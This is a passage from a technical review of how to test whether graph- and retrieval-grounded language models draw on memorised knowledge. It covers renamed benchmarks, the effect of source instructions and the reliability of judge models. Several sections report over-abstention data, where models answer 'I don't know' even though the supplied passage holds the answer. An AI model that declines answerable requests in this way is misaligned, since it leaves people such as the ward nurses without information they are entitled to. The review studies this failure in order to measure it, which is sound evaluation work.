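*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recent facts on a larger scale. Its framework, HybridRAG-Bench, collects scientific preprints from a chosen period and uses a language model to extract a graph from them. It then picks a path through the graph and uses a language model to write a question and answer from the path and the supporting text. The published version has 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics.

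Because the papers are newer than the models' training data, the researchers assume that the models can't answer from memory. But when they asked seven models directly, with no papers or graph, average accuracy ranged from about 20 to 44 per cent across models and subjects. A new paper can repeat older findings, and a good general understanding of a field is often enough to predict a result.

Counterfactual questions, which ask what would change if a method or condition were different, were much easier to answer without the papers than ordinary questions that required several links. Qwen2.5-72B got 56 to 69 per cent of the counterfactual questions right when asked directly and 83 to 92 per cent when asked to reason step by step. It got only 7 to 16 per cent of the ordinary questions right when asked directly. The reference answers to counterfactual questions are cautious explanations, which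 a model can often produce from general knowledge.

When the prompt included only the triples closest to the entities in the question, Qwen's score on counterfactual questions fell to 8 per cent or less. Lin and colleagues found that models often replied "I don't know" in this condition because the triples didn't contain enough evidence. They treat this as excessive caution, but it would be the right response if the models had been told to use no outside knowledge.

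Newer models may also have learned facts that were too recent for older ones. In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues asked three Qwen models a set of film questions from March 2024. The model with a June 2023 cutoff got 24 per cent right, the one with an October 2023 cutoff got 34 per cent, and the one with a mid-2024 cutoff got 44 per cent. Some of the gain may come from better models, but testers who rely on recent facts will have to keep replacing their questions.

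### Renaming an existing benchmark

Renaming entities lets a tester produce new questions without waiting for new facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this with SeedRG, described in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. Given an existing question and its supporting passages, a language model extracts a graph of the steps needed to reach the answer. The model then proposes a replacement for each entity, such as an unfamiliar composer for a famous one, and the system applies the replacements to the question, answer and passages.

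The system then checks the new version in two ways. It extracts the graph again and rejects the version if the structure has changed. It also asks the new question three times without the passages and rejects the version if any reply contains the answer. After a rejection, it tries other names until a version passes.

Liu and colleagues compared this with direct generation, in which a language model wrote questions, passages and answers from scratch. They prompted the model to use different entities and to write questions that nobody could answer without the passage. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly without the passages.

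| Model | Benchmark | Original | Direct generation | SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | HotpotQA | 50.0 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| | WikiHop | 62.9 | 39.0 | 11.4 |
| | QASC | 75.0 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HotpotQA | 45.9 | 31.0 | 13.5 |
| | WikiHop | 38.6 | 42.0 | 12.9 |
| | QASC | 82.0 | 53.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HotpotQA | 31.1 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| | WikiHop | 40.0 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| | QASC | 77.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |

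Liu and colleagues call these closed-book scores "leakage error", but they don't show that a model disobeyed an instruction. SeedRG did better than direct generation in every case. The abstract reports a reduction of at least 78 per cent from the original benchmarks, but the reduction for Claude was only 71 per cent on HotpotQA and 67 per cent on WikiHop. Each QASC question has eight options, so the remaining correct answers are close to what guessing would produce.

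Direct generation failed partly because the model kept choosing names that other models had already learned. One of its questions asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. It also made up a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen, but a model without the passage answered "Vic Briggs", apparently drawing on a real band with that name. It is therefore worth searching for an invented name before using it, as *MemoReason* did.

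### What else renaming changes

SeedRG's questions also became harder to answer with the right passages. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's score with the passages fell from 83.8 per cent on the original questions to 43.2 per cent on the renamed ones. Losing its memory answers would explain some of this. If GPT-5 could have answered half of the questions it failed, in line with its closed-book score on the originals, it would have reached

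0.432 + 0.568 × 0.5 = 0.716

This accounts for about 28 of the 41 points. The rest could come from chance, since there were only 74 questions, or from passages that made less sense after the changes. The structure check can't rule out confusing passages, because a passage can keep the same pattern of links and still become harder to understand.

Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, found a smaller loss of accuracy when models were given the correct path through the graph. They tested 1,055 multiple-choice questions, replacing most entity names with codes but keeping the relation labels and type names, such as "hereditary disorder". Closed-book accuracy fell from 64–69 per cent to 23–26 per cent, no better than always choosing the most common answer letter. With the correct path supplied, Qwen3-32B fell from 96.5 to 91.7 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 97.9 to 90.1 per cent.

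Some of that loss may reflect gaps in the paths. One question asks which disease betaxolol can treat. The path connects the drug to a protein, the protein to a gene and the gene to high blood pressure, but it has no link showing that the drug treats anything. A model that recognises betaxolol can fill the gap from memory. When a code replaces the drug's name, the model has to guess that the chain implies a treatment, and if it has been told strictly to use only the graph, it should abstain.

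Invented names don't always lower accuracy. When Gu and colleagues supplied all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, models did as well or better with invented names. They suggest that familiar names had distracted the models. In *MemoReason*, where people checked the replacements, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points across the nine models. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented subjects matched the real-world answer. This is weak evidence that models avoid relying on memory, because a document with every name changed contains little to prompt the original answer. Accuracy was lowest when about half the entities had new names, which is another reason to rename all of them.

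The method of replacement matters too. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models with a tool that replaced each name with a category and a number. Scores on RGB, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, fell by 22 to 47 points. Telling GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymised didn't help. Labels that kept entities distinct worked better than replacing every name with the same marker. In the ward's graph, using the same marker would make paracetamol and ibuprofen impossible to tell apart. The tool also missed some names, so a question and its passage may sometimes have used different labels for the same thing.

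Renaming can also remove knowledge that the model is allowed to use. Suppose the graph contains (ibuprofen, treats, pain) and a nurse asks what a patient could take for a headache. Recognising a headache as a kind of pain only requires ordinary English. If the tester changes the triple to (D18, treats, S4), the model can no longer make that connection, and its failure has nothing to do with memory of ibuprofen. The tester should replace "ibuprofen" but leave "pain" alone. Software that looks for capital letters can't tell the two words apart, because both are lower case.

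## How much the instruction itself changes

A low leakage rate doesn't prove that the instruction worked, because some models tend to answer from whatever is in the prompt and would keep to the graph without being told to. Most of the tests described so far can't detect this, because they didn't compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without a ban on outside knowledge.

### Measuring the effect

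In the earlier example, a model gave 28 memory answers to 140 questions about altered graphs, with the no-outside-knowledge instruction in the prompt. To find out what the instruction contributed, the tester deletes it, leaves the rest of the prompt alone and asks the 140 questions again. Suppose the model now gives 49 memory answers:

leakage rate without the instruction = 49 / 140 = 35%

leakage rate with the instruction = 28 / 140 = 20%

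instruction effect = 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points

Suppose a second model gives 28 memory answers both with and without the instruction. Its leakage rate is also 20 per cent, but its instruction effect is zero. A nurse has no reason to prefer one model to the other, but the developer learns that the instruction does nothing for the second model. Its 20 per cent rate is its default behaviour, which could change with the next update.

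A model that uses outside knowledge on only 5 per cent of questions without the instruction can improve by at most 5 points with it, so the tester should publish both rates and not just the difference.

The difference also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A drop of 21 memory answers could mean that the model stopped giving the memory answer on 25 questions and started giving it on 4. The 95 per cent interval for the effect would then run from about 8 to 22 points. If the model stopped on 41 and started on 20, the drop would be the same, but the interval would widen to about 4 to 26 points. Running one of the prompts twice would show how many answers change by chance.

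It also matters what replaces the memory answers:

| Prompt | Graph answers | Memory answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 84 | 49 | 7 |
| With the instruction | 98 | 28 | 14 |

Here the instruction removed 21 memory answers but added only 14 graph answers. The other 7 might be needless abstentions.

A third version of the prompt should explicitly permit outside knowledge. A prompt with no instruction leaves it unclear whether the model should keep to the graph. If the model does so by default, its answers will look the same with and without the ban, and only the permissive prompt will show whether wording can change them. Most of the studies below compare a ban with a permission and leave out the prompt with no instruction, so part of the difference they find may come from the permission rather than the ban.

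### Three instructions and three kinds of passage

Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ClashEval) compared three instructions. "Context-exclusive" allows only the supplied passages and requires "I don't know" if none is relevant. "Context-first" lets the model fall back on memory if the passages don't help. "Memory-first" lets it fall back on the passages if it is unsure of its memory. They combined each instruction with passages that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. The correct reply depends on the combination:

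| Instruction | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | Passages irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | The shared answer | The passage's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context-first | The shared answer | The passage's answer | The memory answer |
| Memory-first | The shared answer | The memory answer | The memory answer |

One study tested a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on two public question sets, HotpotQA and DisentQA, and on a new set of 231 questions called URAQ. At most one passage in each prompt was relevant, and in the longest prompts it was among 999 others. Every model gave the correct reply to half of the questions or fewer in at least one of the nine combinations.

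Compared with the instructions that allowed memory, the context-exclusive instruction raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the passages differed from the model's memory. It lowered accuracy by up to 17 points when the passages and the model's memory both contained the right answer.

Most of that loss came from models needlessly answering "I don't know". For each model and question set, the researchers took 100 questions that the model answered correctly when allowed to use memory but failed under the ban, even though a passage contained the answer. "I don't know" made up 52 to 70 per cent of these failures for the small Llama model and 95 to 98 per cent for the large Qwen model. On the ward, a model failing this way would tell a nurse that the graph has no paracetamol limit when it lists one of 3 g.

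When HotpotQA passages were contradictory, the ban raised Qwen's accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered Llama's by up to 10.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama depends more on the context and integrates its memory poorly, while Qwen makes better use of memory when the prompt permits it. This may explain Qwen's gain but not Llama's loss, because a model that already depends on the context shouldn't do worse when told to use nothing else. A developer can't assume that wording that works on one model will work on another.

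These figures don't isolate the effect of the instruction. Every prompt included some instruction about sources, and the paper groups the context-first and memory-first results in its ranges, even though the correct answer for a contradictory passage differs between them. Comparing context-exclusive with context-first is cleaner, because both require the passage's answer in a conflict and tell the model to use relevant information even if it is incorrect. They differ mainly in the word "only" and in what the model should do when nothing is relevant.

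When the passages are irrelevant and the model is told to use no outside knowledge, the correct reply is "I don't know". As the number of passages grew, Llama's accuracy in this condition fell by up to 60.1 points, while Qwen's hardly changed. Llama had evidently begun to answer questions that the passages didn't cover. The score doesn't distinguish between answers from memory and wrong guesses based on the passages.

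Longer prompts affected the permissive instructions too. One URAQ question asks whether plants make their food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis". With a single irrelevant sentence in the prompt, a model that was free to use its memory answered "No". With 1,000 sentences, it explained that the word was photosynthesis, but no longer put its answer in the required format. Wu and colleagues call this laziness, because the model seems to stop searching the passages and rely on memory. Another possible explanation is that models follow instructions less reliably as the prompt grows, since this one also stopped following the formatting rule. Either way, a result from a graph of four triples may not hold for a graph of four thousand, so the test should use graphs as large as the real system's.

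### Graph systems that may or may not use memory

In *Youtu-GraphRAG*, Dong, An and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on systems that search graphs. They had noticed that some published systems tell the model to refuse when a search fails, while others let it use memory or leave the matter unclear. Scores from different papers may therefore reflect different rules.

To compare the systems fairly, they ran each one in two modes. The prompts differ only in what the model should do if the retrieved knowledge "is not enough to answer". In reject mode it must decline, and in open mode it answers from its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when DeepSeek-V3 is the answering model, with the open score first. GraphRAG here means the system Edge and colleagues described.

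| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.7 | 41.6 | 25.7 |
| G-Retriever | 49.0 / 6.7 | 35.8 / 5.0 | 23.5 / 1.7 |
| GraphRAG | 56.1 / 26.4 | 41.8 / 10.0 | 32.2 / 16.5 |
| HippoRAG | 81.7 / 73.1 | 77.9 / 64.0 | 48.3 / 36.2 |
| HippoRAG2 | 81.8 / 74.9 | 77.3 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 37.8 |
| Youtu-GraphRAG | 86.5 / 81.2 | 85.5 / 77.6 | 53.6 / 47.5 |

In open mode, G-Retriever scores slightly worse than the model with no retrieval, so its search contributed little and nearly all its correct answers probably came from the model's memory. HippoRAG and HippoRAG2 score about the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA in open mode but almost 16 points apart in reject mode.

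The gap between the modes depends heavily on how well the search works. Youtu-GraphRAG has a gap of 5 to 8 points and G-Retriever has one of 22 to 42, although both were tested with the same model and the same pair of prompts. A large gap may therefore mean only that more searches failed, rather than that the model was especially obedient. Part of the gap could also be needless abstention of the kind that Wu and colleagues found.

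The reject score also doesn't show how much the model took from the graph, because the prompt has no instruction to use only the retrieved knowledge. A model that found half of an answer in the graph and supplied the rest from memory could reasonably treat that as enough to answer, and the scorer would count the answer as correct. This could have happened often, since DeepSeek-V3 could answer more than half of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. Testing the two modes on altered graphs would show how much the model takes from the graph in each.

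Dong and colleagues tried to rule out answers from memory with the AnonyRAG dataset. They took four classic novels, *Moby-Dick*, *Middlemarch*, *Water Margin* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and replaced the names of people and places with codes, so that Queequeg became PERSON#200 in both the text and the questions. Without retrieval, DeepSeek-V3 scored 8 per cent on the English questions and 10 per cent on the Chinese ones. The researchers had filtered the questions by trying them without documents, which may have lowered these scores. Youtu-GraphRAG scored 43 per cent in both languages.

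Most of these questions are unsuitable for a leakage test because they reward outside knowledge. By the paper's counts, 1,103 of the 1,397 belong to a task called "Anonymity Reversion", which gives the model a coded question and answer and asks for the original names. If the replacement worked, the name Queequeg no longer appears in the supplied text, so the model has to work out from the plot which novel it is reading and remember the character's name. A model under a strict ban should therefore abstain. The remaining questions are multiple choice and more useful, but the paper gives no separate score for them and ran AnonyRAG only in open mode.

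### When documents matter more than the instruction

A model's habit of keeping to supplied material can persist even when it is told it may use memory. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Permitted Knowledge Boundary* while studying a different kind of ban. They made each model an expert in one or more subjects, such as music, and told it to reply "I can't answer" to questions about anything else. If it was unsure of an answer within its subjects, it was to reply "I don't know".

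The experiment covered six small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first got every question without documents. It then took the test again, with documents for about half of the questions it hadn't been able to answer. The new prompt told the model to use "your expert knowledge and the given document", so it could still answer the other questions from memory. The table covers only questions that the models had answered correctly before the test, taken from a set based on WebNLG.

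| Model | Inside the subject, correct: no documents | Inside the subject, correct: with documents | Outside the subject, refused: no documents | Outside the subject, refused: with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97.8% | 9.0% | 47.2% | 97.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 85.8% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 85.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85.3% | 44.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 61.7% | 20.2% | 7.0% | 39.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.8% | 14.7% | 23.3% | 95.1% |
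| Gemma-2-9B | 96.4% | 21.9% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Once documents were in the prompt, most of the models stopped giving answers they knew and were allowed to give. They also became much better at refusing questions outside their subject. Bao and colleagues think the models treated the documents as the limit of what they could use.

Another of their tests supports this. When they added documents on all the subjects, including forbidden ones, the score for refusing forbidden questions fell to zero. The models answered whatever the documents covered, even though the written rule was still there. A leakage test on such a model could give the same excellent result with or without the no-outside-knowledge instruction.

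The size of the drop is uncertain. In a separate breakdown by subject, Llama3-8B answers many more questions correctly with documents than the table above implies, and it rarely replies "I don't know" or "I can't answer" to questions it should have answered. So some of the lost answers may have been wrong answers, or answers that failed the study's exact-match scoring, rather than refusals.

In the results without documents, which bear more directly on bans, five of the six models refused forbidden questions less often when they knew the answer than when they didn't. Llama3-8B refused 47 per cent of the questions it could answer and about 70 per cent of those it couldn't, while Mistral-7B refused 23 and 63 per cent. Vicuna-7B never refused either kind. Tests should therefore measure the effect of the instruction on questions that the model has answered in the closed-book test, because a set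 full of obscure facts would make any ban look more effective than it is.

These models are old and small. The ban also concerns a subject, which is easier to state than the contents of a graph, but such a ban is harder to apply because a question about a footballer's song could count as music or sport.

### Opposite instructions with the same passage

If an instruction controls which source a model uses, reversing the instruction should reverse the answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this on five open models and GPT-5.2. They first identified each model's own answer by asking it to confirm or reject possible answers in several wordings. They then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it implausibly, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it plausibly with an added explanation.

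One task told the model to answer "based only on the given context", and another told it to ignore the passage and use its own belief. Both were multiple choice. For Qwen2.5-14B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Passage | Told to use only the passage | Told to use only memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 87.4 | 76.7 |
| Plausible contradiction | 70.2 | 25.7 |
| Plausible contradiction with explanation | 85.5 | 4.1 |
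| Implausible contradiction | 41.6 | 48.4 |

If the passage plausibly contradicted the model's memory, the model chose the passage's answer 70 per cent of the time when told to. When told to ignore the passage, it gave the correct answer from memory only 26 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining 74 per cent named both answers or picked an unrelated option, but the passage's answer could still have been nearly as common as before. If so, reversing the instruction had little effect on how often the model followed the passage. Counts of each option under both instructions would show whether this happened.

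GPT-5.2, a fairly recent commercial model, can draw on memory when the prompt forbids it and follow a passage that the prompt tells it to ignore. When it was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed with it. When it was told to use only memory, plausible contradictions cut its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent, and implausible ones cut it to 71.8 per cent.

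The task made a large difference. Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question, and some models copied implausible sentences slightly better than true ones. Answering a question from the same passage was much harder. This may help explain why models in the earlier studies wrote out false triples almost perfectly. Asking a system to repeat the graph is therefore a poor test of how it answers nurses' questions.

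*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* claims that models follow false passages when the passages are well argued. Qwen2.5-14B, the smaller Qwen model and Mistral-7B did follow the passage more often when it included an explanation. But models also kept to the short passage more often in the passage-only task when Sun and colleagues repeated it until it was as long as the explained one. A graph can also state a fact several times, so the number of repetitions has to be the same in every version of the prompt.

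Plausibility alone had a less consistent effect. Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer more often when the contradiction was implausible (38 per cent) than when it was plausible (29 per cent), while Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite pattern.

Sun and colleagues also found a problem with using a language model to score replies. In one example, a passage recommended honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and the question was whether toothache can be treated at home. The reply followed the passage, and the reference answer was yes. GPT-4o had been told to compare the reply with the reference answer and not to check the facts, but it marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. In a test of the instruction effect, a judge like this could move graph answers into the "other" column and make the instruction appear to have no effect. Using a program to match short answers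 avoids the problem.

### Does stronger wording help?

People often respond to leakage by putting the instruction in capitals. Sun and colleagues tested three increasingly strong wordings on two small models: "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". As the wording got stronger, average accuracy rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 45.7 to 46.5 to 49.5 per cent, but fell sharply for OLMo2-7B, from 45.2 to 44.5 to 30.8 per cent.

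These averages are a rough guide at best, because they include tasks in which the model was supposed to use memory. Mistral's detailed scores on the passage-only task did not rise steadily with stronger wording when the passage contradicted its memory. Mistral also scored higher with plausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory. This is the opposite of the paper's main results, so something may have gone wrong in that experiment.

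It's probably more useful to change what the instruction asks for than how loudly it asks. Four clauses appear often, and each addresses a different failure:

| Clause | Where it should help | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer only from the facts below." | Altered and silent graphs | The model may refuse harmless steps, such as converting grams to milligrams |
| "If the facts do not contain the answer, say so." | Silent graphs | The model may abstain when the graph does contain the answer |
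| "Some facts may look wrong. Use them as written." | Altered graphs | The model will repeat a clerk's error, such as 30 g for 3 g |
| "Copy the fact that supports your answer." | Altered and silent graphs | The model may find a matching fact for an answer it remembered |

The first clause only bans outside knowledge. The prompt in Sun and colleagues' passage-only task also banned external knowledge and assumptions, but it didn't offer a way to abstain or warn that some facts might seem strange. Accuracy still fell sharply when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. When the graph doesn't contain the answer, a model given only the ban has to infer that it may decline to answer, and a model that habitually answers may fail to do so.

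Permission to abstain fills that gap, but the studies suggest that it also loses answers. The context-exclusive prompt of Wu and colleagues combined a ban with an order to reply "I don't know" when nothing was relevant, and most of the answers it lost turned into that reply. They didn't test the ban without the order, so it isn't clear which of the two caused the abstentions. A narrower instruction such as "If no fact gives the limit, say that the graph does not give it" might help, because the model then has to check for one particular fact.

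There is little evidence on what warnings do. Dell'Oro's prompt and two of the three prompts in the study by Wu and colleagues told models to accept information that looked wrong, but neither study tested the effect of removing the warning. The best sign that a warning helps comes from *OMNIA*, where a similar instruction stopped a model from changing the meaning of triples, but that was a copying task, where conflict does the least harm. A warning might even backfire by prompting the model to look for errors, and only a test with and without it can rule this out.

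None of these studies separately tests the effect of requiring the model to cite triples. In principle, this requirement should help with altered graphs, because a model about to answer 4 g will find no triple with that figure, and a program can reject any answer whose quoted triple isn't in the graph. But copying out a triple before answering may itself draw the model's attention to the graph. To separate this effect from that of the instruction not to use outside knowledge, the tester could include a version that asks the model to copy the relevant triple but doesn't mention outside knowledge.

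To compare the clauses, the tester should start from a prompt with no instruction about sources and add the clauses one at a time, keeping their position in the prompt fixed. The tester should run each version on the same questions with intact, altered and silent graphs, because a clause that reduces leakage on one may cause abstentions on another. With 140 questions, five prompts and three graphs, this takes 2,100 replies per model. The tester should also check the rest of the prompt, because a line such as the one in Dell'Oro's prompt that asked for the answer the model considered "most correct" could cancel out the clause under test.

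## Checking a free-text answer claim by claim

The tests so far mostly score a short answer, such as a dose or a name. A nurse who asks for advice is more likely to get a paragraph, which can give the right dose and then add facts the model learned in training. To find the additions, the tester has to compare every claim in the paragraph with the graph.

### Labelling the claims

Suppose a nurse asks what to know before giving paracetamol on the ward. The model has the original graph, which gives daily limits of 3 g for paracetamol and 1.2 g for ibuprofen, lists paracetamol as an ingredient of co-codamol, and records the Hales' marriage. The model replies:

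> The limit for paracetamol on this ward is 3 g a day. Co-codamol contains paracetamol, so it counts towards that limit. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver. Ibuprofen has a lower limit of 1.2 g a day.

The tester first splits the reply into claims that can each be true or false separately, and replaces words such as "it" with the names they stand for. For each claim, the tester then looks for a triple, or a short chain of triples, that implies it without any further facts about drugs.

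| Claim | Triples that support it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The ward's paracetamol limit is 3 g a day | Paracetamol limit | Supported |
| Co-codamol contains paracetamol | Co-codamol's contents | Supported |
| The paracetamol in co-codamol counts towards the 3 g | Co-codamol's contents and paracetamol limit | Supported |
| Too much paracetamol can damage the liver | None | Absent |
| The ward's ibuprofen limit is 1.2 g a day | Ibuprofen limit | Supported |
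| The ibuprofen limit is lower than the paracetamol limit | Both limits | Supported |

The sentence about the liver is true, but nothing in the graph supports it. So 1 of the 6 claims, or 17 per cent, is absent from the graph. Counting whole sentences instead would give 1 in 4, or 25 per cent, so testers can compare their figures only if they split replies in the same way.

An average over many replies also doesn't show how the absent claims are spread. If 50 replies contain 300 claims and 30 of those claims are absent from the graph, the share is 10 per cent whether the 30 come from 30 different replies or from only five. The tester should therefore also report how many replies contain at least one absent claim.

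The third label is "contradicted". A reply that gives the ward's limit as 4 g contradicts the graph, because a drug can have only one maximum. A claim that co-codamol contains codeine is absent, not contradicted, because a drug can have several ingredients. The tester should report contradicted claims separately and compare them with the closed-book answers. The 4 g is very likely leakage, and a report that gave only the share of absent claims would leave it out.

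Greetings, questions and general advice such as "check with the pharmacist" need no source. But "check with the pharmacist if the patient weighs under 50 kg" implies that weight affects the dose, a medical fact the graph doesn't contain.

### What LLM-KAT measures

Published methods automate parts of this procedure. Sheikhi and colleagues built the Knowledge Attachment Test, or LLM-KAT, to check whether a reply in a conversation uses its intended triple. They took about 37,000 turns from OpenDialKG, each with its own triple. They gave the model the conversation and the triples, and told it to write two or three sentences and "stick to the knowledge".

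To score a reply, the test hides one entity in the triple. For example, (Iron Man, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.) becomes (Iron Man, starred_actors, X). A second model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, then has to copy the words that fill X from the reply, or report that nothing does. A program compares those words with the hidden entity and gives an F1 score for their word overlap.

The researchers ran every conversation twice, once with real names and once with codes such as "P1" for a person and "F1" for a film. They used QwQ-32B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, to replace the names because a language model can match "RDJ" and "Robert Downey Jr." to the same person. The table shows the average F1 score per turn, out of 100.

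| Model | Real names | Codes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 76.0 | 76.4 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.8 | 89.2 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 85.6 | 89.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4 | 83.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.9 | 88.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.6 | 90.1 | +3.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 91.2 | +6.0 |

Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that replacing names with codes keeps models from using outside knowledge about the entities. In one conversation, a model treated Julia Roberts as Tom Hanks's wife when given real names, but not when given codes. The replies also stayed readable with codes. An automatic naturalness score fell by at most 3.5 points and rose for two of the seven models.

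Part of the gain may come from the scoring. A reply that calls the actor "Downey" matches one of the three words in "Robert Downey Jr." and gets an F1 of 50, even though it used the right triple. A code such as P1 has no short form, so a reply that mentions it gets full marks. Scoring the real-name replies against a list of accepted variants would show how much of the difference remains.

A stricter prompt also raised the DeepSeek models' scores, by 2 to 3 points with real names. It told them to use only facts that the triples directly supported and to introduce no new ones. The 14B and 32B models scored higher with codes and the short prompt than with real names and the strict prompt, while the 7B model did the opposite. Combining codes with the strict prompt gave the highest score at every size.

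The paper also reports that scores rise gradually from real names to "half anonymised" data to codes. But the half-anonymised dataset takes half of its examples from each of the other two, so its score should fall between theirs by simple averaging. For the 7B model it fell slightly below both, at 75.3, which suggests that a change of less than a point is noise.

LLM-KAT doesn't detect the kind of leakage in the ward example. Given (paracetamol, maximum daily dose on this ward, X), it would give the four-sentence reply full marks for containing "3 g", because it doesn't check the sentence about the liver. A tester needs LLM-KAT to measure whether the reply includes the supplied fact, and the share of absent claims to measure how much of the reply isn't in the graph. The second measure isn't enough alone, since a model could avoid absent claims by writing almost nothing.

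LLM-KAT may not penalise a reply that omits the triple. According to the paper, it computes F1 only on the cases that the second model labels answerable. If this also applied to the main results, a reply that omitted its triple would have been excluded from the average instead of scoring zero.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of whether long replies keep to supplied material, and it uses documents as that material. It has 1,719 tasks in fields including medicine, law and finance. People wrote a request for each document, and every prompt tells the model to use only that document, in one case with the sentence "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." The documents average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the longest has 32,000.

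Judge models check whether each reply is grounded, meaning that the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A reply fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, so the reply about paracetamol would fail because of its claim about the liver. The judges also fail replies that avoid the request, such as a summary of a company's troubles that mentions only "challenges". Without this rule, a model could get a high score by being vague.

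The current version keeps the same tasks but uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges and averages their scores. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for 15 models, including these:

| Model | Replies judged grounded and responsive |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
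| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Most of these scores have a margin of about 2 points either way. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, listed GPT-5.2 as the leader with 76.2 per cent. The best score in the first version was 83.6 per cent, but the judges have since changed, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

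The same suite includes a closed-book quiz, and the results show no sign that models that recall more facts keep to documents less. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest quiz score and came fourth on grounding, while o4-mini did badly on both.

These scores aren't leakage rates, because a reply may fail for containing a misreading or an invention rather than remembered information. Replies that pass may still have come from memory, since the documents are unaltered web pages that the models may have seen in training, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge. The test also has no runs without the instruction, so it can't measure the instruction's effect.

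### When the judge already knows the fact

A judge model also has knowledge from training, so it may accept a claim because it is true, without finding support in the graph. For example, it may accept that too much paracetamol can damage the liver. The judge's prompt therefore also needs an instruction to use no outside knowledge, and the judge may not follow it any better than the model under test.

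Jacovi and colleagues tried several prompts on about 400 human-labelled replies, roughly 60 of them ungrounded. The table compares three of the prompts. One required a verdict on the whole reply, and the other two required a label for each sentence. The stricter of these two barred the judge from using world knowledge unless it was "truly trivial".

| Judge | Error | Whole reply | Each sentence | Each sentence, strict |
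|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Passed an ungrounded reply | 73% | 47% | 34% |
| | Failed a grounded reply | 7% | 31% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Passed an ungrounded reply | 95% | 69% | 56% |
| | Failed a grounded reply | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Passed an ungrounded reply | 94% | 53% | 32% |
| | Failed a grounded reply | 1% | 12% | 17% |

When judges gave one verdict on the whole reply, they missed most ungrounded replies. They caught many more when they labelled each sentence, which is good evidence for checking replies in pieces, though Claude and GPT-4o then also rejected more good replies.

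The strict prompt reduced missed failures by a further 13 to 21 points, as expected if judges had been using world knowledge to accept claims. But the strict prompt also required clearer evidence and included an extra example of an unsupported sentence, so the ban on world knowledge may not have caused the reduction.

Newer judges still make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 320 labelled replies, and the published precision and recall imply that 68 were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of those 68, and GPT-5 passed 22. They also failed 17 and 27 per cent of the grounded replies. If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only

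(83.3 + 72.6) / 2 = 78 per cent

GPT-5.2's 76.2 per cent would then be close to the maximum. But the rates can't be the same for every model, because a model whose replies were all ungrounded would score about 42 per cent, and o4-mini scored 29. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for spotting large differences between models than for estimating how many replies are grounded.

Judges may also favour replies from their own model, which they scored about 3 per cent higher on average in the first version. In the current version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both serve as judges and appear in the results.

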